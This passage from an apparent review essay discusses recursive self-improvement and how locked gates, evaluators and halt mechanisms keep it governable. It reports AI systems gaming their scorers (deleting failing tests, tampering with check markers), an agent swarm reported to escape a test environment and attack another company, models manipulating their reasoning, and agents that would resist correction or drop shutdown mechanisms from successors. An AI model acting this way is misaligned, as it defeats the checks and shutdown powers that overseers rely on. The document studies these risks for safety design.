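Two-Gate works only if the gate stays intact. Wang and colleagues warn that a learner which can edit the gate may come under pressure to weaken it, and they suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to it to preserve the same cap. The learner can still switch to a different learning method and keep the guarantee, provided the family of rules stays bounded and the new method finds the rule that fits the examples best, or nearly so.

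The owners of the calendar program could similarly lock the tests and the merge rule but let the agent rewrite the routine that drafts its skills. The agent would then have a fixed governing layer and a changing updater, so an argument about the limits of a fixed updater would not apply to it. The owners could also do the reverse and fix the drafting routine but give the agent write access to its tests, which would be much less safe.

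Yudkowsky's essay allows for the safer arrangement. Even an AI that rewrote itself completely would run on machine code and obey the laws of physics, which he calls "a protected level of a sort". Neither would limit the AI as the unchanging brain limits people, because neither does any of the optimizing. A locked halt mechanism or permission rule is protected in much the same sense, since it doesn't search for improvements.

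The evaluator is a harder case, because choosing among candidates is part of the search. Natural selection works by filtering random mutations, so a filter can account for most of the improvement. If the calendar agent drafted its skills at random, its progress would depend almost entirely on the tests, and locking them would nearly lock the whole improving process. The more intelligently it drafts skills, the more of the improvement comes from the drafts and the less fixed tests hold it back.

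A fixed test suite can no longer guide the agent once the calendar program passes every test, because it cannot distinguish a better version from one that is just as good. An evaluator that measures speed, or the number of bug reports resolved, would be useful for longer. The owners could also write harder tests, because they can change the governing layer even though the agent cannot.

The weights limit how capable the agent can become, and this limit is separate from the updater and the governing layer. A developer can raise it by training a new model, and the old agent may do much of that work without changing itself.

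## What if an AI leaves itself alone and builds a better successor?

To develop a new model, researchers think of a change to the design or the data, write the code, try it on a small model, fix the bugs and compare scores. If the change helps, they add it to the next large training run, which produces a new set of weights. An AI agent can do many of these jobs. It can also write training examples for the new model or grade the new model's answers during training. When the new model is ready, it replaces the old one in the harness and helps build the next model.

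The improvement is in this successor, while the old model's weights stay the same. This is Yampolskiy's indirect form of recursive self-improvement.

### Drexler's case for improvement without a self-modifying agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that automated AI research was the most direct route to an intelligence explosion and did not require an agent that rewrites itself. He pictured a collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as proposing network designs, tuning the training or testing the results. Together they could improve every part of AI technology, including themselves. Developers would install the better versions, much as programmers install a new compiler, and no service would need the goal of improving itself.

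Drexler also thought people could supervise this process without slowing it much. Research on algorithms does little in the outside world, so they could concentrate on the applications developers build with the results.

Critics doubt that developers would stop at bounded services. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had already argued against a similar idea in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that waits for a person to choose every step is slower and less useful than one that decides which experiment to run next. Competing companies therefore have a strong incentive to build agents, even if nobody needs them in principle.

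So far, Drexler seems right that AI can speed up AI research without modifying itself, since AI companies do this with models whose weights are fixed while they work. But his critics seem right that agents would do the work, since these models run for hours, start other agents and choose many of their own steps. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Even research on algorithms can therefore affect the outside world if agents carry it out.

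### How much of the work do models do?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold increase in output, which Anthropic suspects was also somewhat high.

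Tests with a fixed goal give clearer evidence. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code is, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its large models 52 times as fast.

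Agents have also run a whole research project, in which Anthropic asked a group of them to study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant matching the weak model's own performance, and 100% meant matching the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

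Models are weaker at deciding what to try next, though Anthropic has some evidence of progress. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person had taken an investigation in an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest an alternative. Another Claude model, which was shown how the investigation ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the person's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 other cases where the person had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

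Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from under 1% in February, according to the company's own index, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The index relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

OpenAI gives a similar account. In September it announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and aimed to have an automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

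In October, OpenAI's agents needed no human intervention to complete 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI points out that researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so the models may account for only part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

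OpenAI also interviewed its researchers about where ideas came from. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. If the researchers are right, an AI system has contributed ideas as well as labor to a later model.

### How much faster is progress?

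More code and more experiments don't necessarily mean faster progress, since the extra experiments might lead nowhere. The obvious test is to have some people work with AI and others without it. METR (2026) tried this with software developers and concluded that the results had become unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

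In its study of Anthropic, METR instead compared the company's recent progress with its earlier progress. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

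Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

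METR's staff guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, and if the effects are additive, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, but they thought other factors had played a larger part in late 2025. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and faster progress on those might not carry over to messier work.

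Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible reason, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgment.

A doubling would imply a much larger speedup for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research on algorithms in turn needs both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

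$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labor} \times \text{computing power}}$$

With the same computing power, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labor. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, raises the final estimate to about ten because the easiest ideas have already been found. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold speedup. The estimate depends heavily on the formula. If labor's exponent were 0.7 instead of 0.5, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labor.

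Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggests that the best models in September could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person 26.7 hours. This is 133 times his figure for research tasks inside OpenAI, which works out at about 12 minutes. His comparison uses data from OpenAI and Google, so it does not refute METR's finding about Anthropic, but it is a reason not to assume that faster gains on benchmarks will bring equally fast gains in research.

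A doubled rate also doesn't prove recursion, because AI could double the pace of research once and then help no further, leaving progress at the new rate. For the process to compound, each model has to speed up work on the next by more than the last one did. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic has already run into one in human code review. If review takes one day in five and AI reduces the other four to nothing, the work can go at most five times as fast, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

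### What does the successor inherit?

A rule against self-modification does not cover what an agent builds, just as a gate on an old agent does not cover the model that replaces it. For example, an agent that writes the harness for its company's next model could leave out the halt mechanism without breaking the rule.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues considered this problem in *Corrigibility* (2015), a paper about agents that let people correct them or shut them down. One requirement is that an agent preserve people's ability to shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so it may build other agents only if they accept correction too.

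They then tested a proposal for getting an agent to accept a shutdown button. The agent's utility, the quantity it tries to maximize, is

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f & \text{if someone presses it} \end{cases}$$

*U_N* rewards normal work and *U_S* rewards shutting down. The term *f* is compensation, set so that the agent expects to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. For any action *a*,

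$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

When the agent chooses an action, the compensation cancels out whatever would happen after a press, leaving

$$E[U \mid a] = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a]$$

The agent therefore plans as if nobody will ever press the button. It gains nothing by guarding the button and still shuts down if someone presses it. But it applies the same calculation when building a successor. Suppose a successor without a halt mechanism would do 100 units of useful work, and one with a halt mechanism would do 98 because the mechanism uses some of its computing power. The agent will build the one without the mechanism, although it would obey the button itself. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

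Current language models do not maximize a formula like this, so the result does not predict their behavior. It does show that an agent can have a good rule about its own shutdown that does not carry over to anything it builds. Developers have to extend the rule to successors explicitly or check the successors.

A successor may also inherit traits that nobody chose to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a model favor owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number, then trained a second copy of the original model on the sequences. The second copy named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward, although the training data never mentioned owls.

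The same thing happened with a harmful trait. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned model write numbers too. Earlier training had led this model to give harmful answers its developers did not intend. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models trained on numbers from normal models. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning.

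This hidden transfer generally failed when the two models came from different starting weights. Cloud and colleagues proved that when the models share starting weights, a small enough training step on the first model's output moves the second toward the first, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. So the risk is greatest when a company makes several versions from one base model. A successor that starts from new random weights is probably much safer from this kind of transfer, but it can still learn from visible features of its training data, such as code that takes shortcuts to pass a test.

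A developer can't rule out inheritance by reading the training data, since the numbers looked harmless. Testing the successor's behavior is more useful, though tests can miss rare faults. Anthropic thinks the occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Whether misalignment would grow or fade over several generations is an open question, since a company that tests each model and discards the bad ones may remove faults faster than training adds them.

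### Who governs the loop?

The company, rather than any single program, decides whether a new model is built. It chooses the data, provides the computers, starts the training run and decides who may use the result. At OpenAI, according to its September account, people still set research priorities, judge results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The governing layer for successors is therefore mostly company procedures. In November 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic announced new procedures.

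In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release. The first review matters most here because a model can begin to help build its successor on a large scale once staff are using it. The review can keep a model with known faults out of that work, but it cannot prevent harm during the earlier research stage or catch a fault that no test has revealed.

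OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case can stop a project if its developers have to admit they lack the evidence. But it is only as good as that evidence, and one important source is becoming less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that the company could rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning to check its intentions. Kahn reports that advanced models can manipulate this reasoning and can complete some complex tasks without writing any.

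Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in such arguments. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

OpenAI has a central emergency system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, which is fast enough to interrupt an agent in the middle of a long task. But someone or something has to notice the problem first, and stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. If it has added code to the next model's training program or examples to the training data, they stay there until someone removes them.

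Stopping one model may not slow the research much, either. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, in the training work OpenAI analyzed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The restriction limited work on a potentially dangerous model, as intended, but most of the freed computing power went to other models, which could also contribute to a successor.

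Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The wait gives testers time to find problems before the model influences its successor. It can't stop a fault that takes longer to appear, and older models can continue the research in the meantime. If a new model arrived every 90 days, Anthropic would do this research without its newest model about 16% of the time, but the previous model would make up some of the loss.

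These procedures also leave the company to judge its own progress. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which is met when capabilities advance at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version Anthropic considered it plausible that the factor exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes that it already has.

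METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR could say so publicly, but Anthropic had invited it in and controlled what it could publish. Pachocki has called for the companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, enforced by outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies.

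AI is also taking over some of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to the codebase before they can merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website. But Claude also writes most of the code, and as it writes more, people have less time to examine each change. A company can keep every approval step and still come to depend on one model to review another's work.

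## Why would putting the governing layer out of reach make a system safer?

A company's approval steps give it little control over a system that can weaken them. If a system can change how it is scored and keeps whichever changes score best, it may eventually keep one that makes the scoring easier. If nothing in the system can rewrite the approval steps, any property they check will carry over from each version to the next. And if people alone control how the system is halted and restored to an earlier version, they can deal with faults that the approval steps missed.

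Some theorists have argued that a rational agent would protect its own goals, which might make locking the governing layer unnecessary. A theorem supports this argument, but its conditions are hard to meet.

### How selection weakens a scorer within reach

Suppose the calendar program passes 80 of its 100 tests, and the agent drafts two changes. One fixes three bugs, which raises the score to 83%. The other deletes 15 of the tests that the program fails, so that it passes 80 of 85, or 94%. If the system keeps whichever change scores higher, it will keep the deletion. The agent may not be trying to cheat, since it may have judged those tests out of date.

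The effect also lasts, because the next round uses the shorter test suite. The new scores don't show that 15 tests are missing, and the same rule won't restore them, since that would lower the score to 80%. Selection by score therefore lets the tests become easier but not harder.

The measured score *m* of a version *S* under an evaluator *J* has two parts:

$$m(S, J) = q(S) + b(S, J)$$

Here *q* is the real quality of the version and *b* is the evaluator's error in that version's favor. Selection rewards an increase in either. Locking *J* prevents a version from creating new errors by editing *J*, but the version can still raise its score by exploiting errors that *J* already makes. Gong and colleagues similarly point out that a fixed evaluator with a bias can also favor unsafe updates.

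A system can also change *b* without touching the evaluator's code. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that loses its grip on an object. The robot could hide the failure by editing the program that checks grasps, or by moving the camera so that the program gets a misleading picture. A lock therefore has to cover the evaluator's inputs as well as its code.

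Whether a weakness matters in the long run depends on what the system keeps. Gong and colleagues compare two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and saves nothing, while the other saves it as a skill, earns a high score with it and reuses it in later work. A model trained on that work may learn to do the same. An evaluator that measures only completed tasks will favor the second agent. An evaluator that also checks for permission violations can reject the skill before it spreads, as long as the agent can't remove that check.

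### A proof that a locked gate preserves what it checks

The argument for a locked gate is a proof by induction, which shows that a statement holds at the start and that each step preserves it. Let *P* be a property that people want every version of a system to have, such as being unable to send data outside the company's network. *P*(*S*ₜ) means the version in round *t* has this property, and *G*(*S*ₜ) means the original gate still controls every change to that version.

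**Start.** People check the first version and install the gate, so *P*(*S*₀) and *G*(*S*₀) are both true.

**Step.** Suppose that *P*(*S*ₜ) and *G*(*S*ₜ) are true and the system proposes a new version. Because *G*(*S*ₜ) is true, the proposal has to go through the original gate. If the gate rejects it, the system stays as it was. If the gate admits it, the new version has *P*, because the gate admits only versions that do. The change also leaves the gate intact, so the gate will control the next change too. In either case,

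$$P(S_t) \wedge G(S_t) \;\Rightarrow\; P(S_{t+1}) \wedge G(S_{t+1})$$

By induction, every later version has *P*, whether the system has changed ten times or ten million times. The proof relies on four assumptions:

- The gate judges correctly, meaning that it never admits a version without *P*. It may reject good versions, which slows progress but doesn't affect the proof.
- Every change passes through the gate, including changes to memory, skills and any files that the harness loads automatically.
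- No permitted change alters the gate indirectly, for example by modifying a program that the gate runs.
- *P* is the property that matters. The proof works equally well for a useless property.

The gate in this proof examines each new version as a whole. This is stricter than approving each change separately, because updates that are safe individually may not be safe in combination, as Gong and colleagues warn. For example, one skill might let the calendar agent read customers' email addresses and another might let it post to a public website. Either skill could be harmless alone, but an agent with both could leak the addresses.

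Since the gate checks *P* directly in every version, the main difficulty in the induction is establishing *G*, the claim that the gate itself survives. If the system could replace its gate, the old gate would have to check that the new one was at least as strict. A Gödel machine would prove this, but working systems rely on tests, and a slightly lax gate might approve a laxer one. A lock avoids this problem by preventing the system from installing a new gate.

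Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that in any round the gate has at most a probability *ε* of admitting a version without *P*. Over *n* rounds,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one wrong admission}) \leq n\varepsilon$$

If *ε*, the bound on the risk in a single round, is 0.1%, the risk over 100 rounds is at most 10%. The total risk grows with the number of rounds, but *ε* stays the same as long as the gate and the difficulty of judging the proposals don't change. If the system could also rewrite its gate, and each rewrite doubled *ε*, after ten rewrites *ε* would exceed 100% and no longer limit the risk.

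The proof sets no limit on capability. David Chalmers's argument for superintelligence, as Yampolskiy reports it, is also an induction, and it is compatible with the proof. Each system in a series could be more capable than the last while the gate preserved *P*, as long as a better version with *P* always existed and the gate could recognize it.

### Halting and rollback

People won't think of every property a gate should check, and some faults will appear only in use. If they can stop the system and restore an earlier version, the harm from an overlooked fault depends largely on how soon they notice it. Suppose the calendar agent makes 20 changes a day, and its owners discover after three days that one of its skills corrupts users' appointments. They have at most 60 changes to examine. They can restore the version from before the skill was added and add a check for corrupted appointments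 to the gate, so the proof covers this property from then on.

This works only if the agent can't disable the halt mechanism, alter the log or delete the saved versions. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend giving the updater only the permissions it needs for its current experiment, while a separately controlled service keeps the emergency stops, the robot's workspace limits and the authority to approve new versions. This is meant to prevent any single permission from letting a system rewrite both a candidate and every mechanism that could assess it.

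A system that can undo its own changes doesn't offer the same protection. Ren and colleagues describe learning programs from the 1990s that used the success-story algorithm, which undid self-modifications by backtracking and was meant to keep long-term reward accelerating. This can remove unhelpful changes, but it would keep a harmful change that raised the reward. People need to be able to reverse changes that count as successes by the system's own measure.

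Rollback has limits even when people control it. Gong and colleagues note that deleting a bad skill doesn't remove other skills or later models that the system derived from it, so the log has to record how each skill and model was derived. Luo and colleagues add that a robot's old control program may not work with newer parts of its software, and that restoring all of them together still won't repair a crushed object. A halt mechanism and limits on each trial are therefore most important where the damage is permanent.

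### From the reference monitor to self-improving AI

The idea of a check beyond a program's reach comes from computer security. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, even though some of them might write hostile programs. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data or a device against a record of what the user may do. The monitor had to be tamperproof, operate on every access, and be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

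These requirements closely match the assumptions in the proof. No permitted change can alter a tamperproof gate, and no change can bypass a gate that operates on every access. Thorough analysis and testing give people reason to believe that the gate applies its check correctly. Anderson's requirements do not cover the remaining assumption, that the gate checks the right property, because that depends on the security policy the monitor enforces.

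The comparison is closest for permissions. Whether a program may open a particular file has a definite answer, which a short program can look up. It is much harder to decide whether a new version of an AI agent is safe to use, and the evaluator may itself be a large neural network, which nobody can analyze completely. Engineers can use Anderson's methods to protect the evaluator from tampering, but these methods don't show them how to make its decisions accurate.

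In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues applied a similar principle to a system that programs itself. Their design starts from a small "seed" of code and learns from experience, adding and deleting its own components as it runs. A prototype learned to hold a spoken dialogue by observing people. They wrote that the system must never be able to rewrite certain parts of itself, such as the one that manages its motivations. A system that could rewrite this part might free itself from its designers' constraints. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine could in principle rewrite all its software, co-wrote the report.

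Nivel and colleagues protected the system's goals but let an outside operator give it only indirect instructions, which it would evaluate in light of what it knew. Such a design could preserve the system's motivations perfectly and still leave people without a reliable way to stop it if those motivations turned out to be wrong.

*GOLEM* (2014), by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, describes a system meant to either keep pursuing its original goals or stop acting altogether. An outer program searches for better versions of the programs that act, make predictions and carry out the search itself, and a goal evaluator scores the probable effects of each candidate. In the basic form of the design, the outer program and the goal evaluator stay fixed. Goertzel gave an informal argument that GOLEM might achieve its aim.

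Recent proposals focus more on who approves a change. Gong and colleagues would let a coding agent propose new skills but not alter its security tests or expand its own permissions. They want changes to the evaluator or the updater to be approved by an authority that the proposed update can't modify or replace. Luo and colleagues ask for "protected success evaluation", a source of judgments that the candidate can't rewrite but that can still reveal the relevant physical failures. It might combine human review, trials that the system hasn't seen and measurements that it can't overwrite. The same people may propose, approve, run and judge a change, as long as these steps don't all depend on one part that the system can alter. Some developers already advertise a locked layer. Dobrin and Chmiel (2026) claim in *ARYA* that no component of their company's system, including its self-improvement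 engine, can switch off or bypass its safety kernel.

### Would a rational agent protect its own goals?

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. An agent whose goal is to win at chess is more likely to win future games if it keeps that goal. It would therefore refuse a change that replaced the goal, just as a person who loves their children would refuse a pill that made them indifferent to them.

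Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when this is true. In their model, an agent can replace its utility function or its policy, the rule by which it acts. Each time it acts in the world, it also chooses which version of itself will act next. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it judges the future | What it expects after changing itself | Result |
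|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | To act according to its present plan | It adopts a utility function that always gives the highest value |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function | To act as if nothing had changed | It is indifferent to changing itself and may do so harmfully |
| Realistic | By its present utility function | To act as the new version would | It makes only changes that serve its present goals |

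Suppose the chess agent discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. The hedonistic agent uses the bug because it will then rate every future position as perfect. The realistic agent predicts that the new version would have no reason to win. It judges that outcome by its current utility function, so it leaves the function alone.

The realistic agent assigns a value to each pair of an action *a* and a next policy *π′*:

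$$Q(a, \pi') = E\left[\,u + \gamma\, V_u(\pi')\,\right]$$

Here *u* is the utility the agent receives now, *V_u*(*π′*) is the future utility the next policy would earn by the agent's present standard, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. If a policy would act worse by that standard in a situation that might arise, choosing it lowers *Q*, so a perfect optimizer will reject it without a separate check. The next version is therefore optimal by the original standard and chooses its own successor in the same way. Everitt and colleagues use induction to extend this result to every later version.

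Their result doesn't guarantee that the goals are good. An agent with a badly specified goal will preserve that goal too, and Everitt and colleagues note that it will resist its designers' attempts to correct the mistake. The theorem also doesn't cover inputs, so an agent that keeps its original utility function might still alter the chess program to report a win.

Despite these limitations, there is a good case for shaping an agent's motives. Everitt and colleagues point out that a highly intelligent agent would be difficult to stop from modifying itself, so it should be more robust to build one that doesn't want to. A lock is also less likely to fail if the agent isn't looking for a way around it. But developers can't yet confirm a neural network's motives by inspecting its weights, and a lock is most valuable when they are unsure of those motives.

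The theorem also requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, replaced it with an agent whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount *ε*. After *t* − 1 opportunities to change itself, the value that it may be losing can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

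The second term is the most value the agent could ever obtain, so the agent can't lose more than that. The first term grows exponentially because the agent discounts the future. A loss of *δ* at step *t* counts as only *γ*ᵗ⁻¹*δ* when the agent makes its first decision. An agent that tolerates an error of *ε* now may therefore accept a successor that makes a far larger error later.

For example, suppose *γ* is 0.9, so the agent can obtain at most 10, and *ε* is 0.01. The possible loss is about 0.08 after 20 steps, 0.68 after 40, and the full 10 after 66. An agent that has the same small error but can't modify itself would lose at most 0.01 from any point onward.

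Other imperfections don't grow in this way. If an agent chooses perfectly but its utility function is slightly wrong at each step, its loss is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With the same numbers this is 0.2, however many times the agent has modified itself. Tětek and colleagues find a similar constant limit for an agent with slightly wrong beliefs about the world. This agent still chooses the best successor by its own standard, so its original mistake persists but doesn't grow.

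These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. Current language models also don't choose their successors by maximizing an explicit utility function. But every real agent makes some imperfect choices, so the results remove the main reason for thinking that rationality alone would make a governing layer unnecessary. Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody can correct the agent's goals or behavior. A gate that judged each version by the same outside standard would not discount later errors as the agent does, and people could use the halt mechanism before the losses grew large.

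### What happened when the checks were within reach

EURISKO, one of the earliest self-modifying programs, gave each of its problem-solving rules a score for usefulness. Its creator, Douglas Lenat, reported in 1983 that one rule had reached nearly the highest possible score by taking credit for discoveries that other rules had made. Because the rules could change EURISKO's code, they could also have changed any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat moved a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it. Ren and colleagues cite Schmidhuber's view that much of EURISKO's success also came from its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive rules by hand.

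More recently, in a separate experiment, researchers asked the Darwin Gödel Machine to reduce a common fault in which a language model writes out the result of a tool it never used. The system inserted special markers when an agent really used a tool. A checking function then looked for those markers in text the model had written itself, where they would show that it was imitating a tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that one variant scored highly on the predefined checks without solving the problem. Instead, it had interfered with the markers the checks relied on. Another variant made some progress without doing this, so interference was not the only alternative to failure.

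This is the camera problem in software, because the agent could affect the evidence the evaluator received. The researchers also found that agents exploited the checks more often when they could see the checking functions. Denying an agent write access to an evaluator may therefore not be enough, and hiding how the evaluator works can help. But hiding it is a weaker protection, since an agent may learn the rules from its scores.

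A check that a system can alter may also fail even when the system doesn't tamper with it. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that write and improve control programs for robots. In one part, simulated robots practiced without an outside judge, so each agent had to build its own test of success. One agent based its test for placing objects on 16 attempts. Three had failed, and in all three the object hadn't moved. The test could therefore recognize when an object hadn't moved, but the agent had never tried it on one that moved to the wrong place.

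The test marked 699 later attempts as successful, and it was wrong about 91% of them. The agent also used the test to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. It saved the test's result in memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. This run succeeded in 4.6% of attempts, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two runs with the same setup but without the faulty test. Some of the gap may be chance, because identical setups often produced different results in this study.

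Locking this test would not have corrected it, and locking it after the first session would have made the error permanent. The agent needed a judge outside its own improvement process, or at least a rule requiring it to recheck what it had saved. Wang and colleagues observe that nothing in the process required such a check, so errors lasted as long as useful skills did.

In one set of experiments with physical robots, an outside evaluator compared images from before and after each attempt. Practice on most tasks ended after ten successes in a row. Six practice runs reached that target, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded in all ten scenes arranged by a human operator, and two succeeded in only four. The agents had set up their own practice scenes, which were often too easy. In one task, the robot had to push a T-shaped block into position. An agent using Claude Opus 5 practiced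 from 64 starting positions, only 10 of which required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10 scenes. The agent had no control over the evaluator, but it chose the cases that the evaluator judged. If a run of successes is to decide when a robot is ready, the governing layer should include those cases too.

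## Do agents still improve when their governing layer is locked?

Several agents have improved while people prevented them from altering how changes were scored and approved, so locking the governing layer doesn't rule out improvement. Early evidence came from the Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents, whose scores rose on benchmarks they couldn't edit. It is harder to tell how much improvement a lock prevents.

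Four systems from 2026 set explicit limits on what an agent may change. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a language model that controls a simulated robot arm and learns better instructions for itself. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) presents an agent that works on open research problems. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a general-purpose agent of the same name that rewrites its own program, and reports on a copy that has run for months. In *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly revises its answers under checks for drift, a gradual departure from how it first behaved.

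| System | What the agent may change | What it may not change | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot agent | Rules and facts in the text its model reads | The weights, the tests, the gate and its safety condition | A program that rejects any other edit |
| Infinity Machine | Prompts, tools, skills, notes and its procedure for proposing changes | The scorers, hidden tests, gate and budget | Sandboxes that do not contain these files |
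| Ouroboros | Most of its own program | The emergency stop, the spending limit and, in some modes, the governance files | A separate supervising program and a review of each change |
| SAHOO | Its answer to the current task | The weights, the constraints and the drift limit | The program that runs the cycles |

The Infinity Machine has the strictest separation. Its locked part, which Ganesan calls the kernel, scores each solution in a fresh sandbox and keeps its own record of the tools an agent used, so it doesn't depend on the agent's account. Agents see a public score, but a hidden test determines what counts. If a proposed change alters a kernel file by even one byte, the gate rejects it before any testing.

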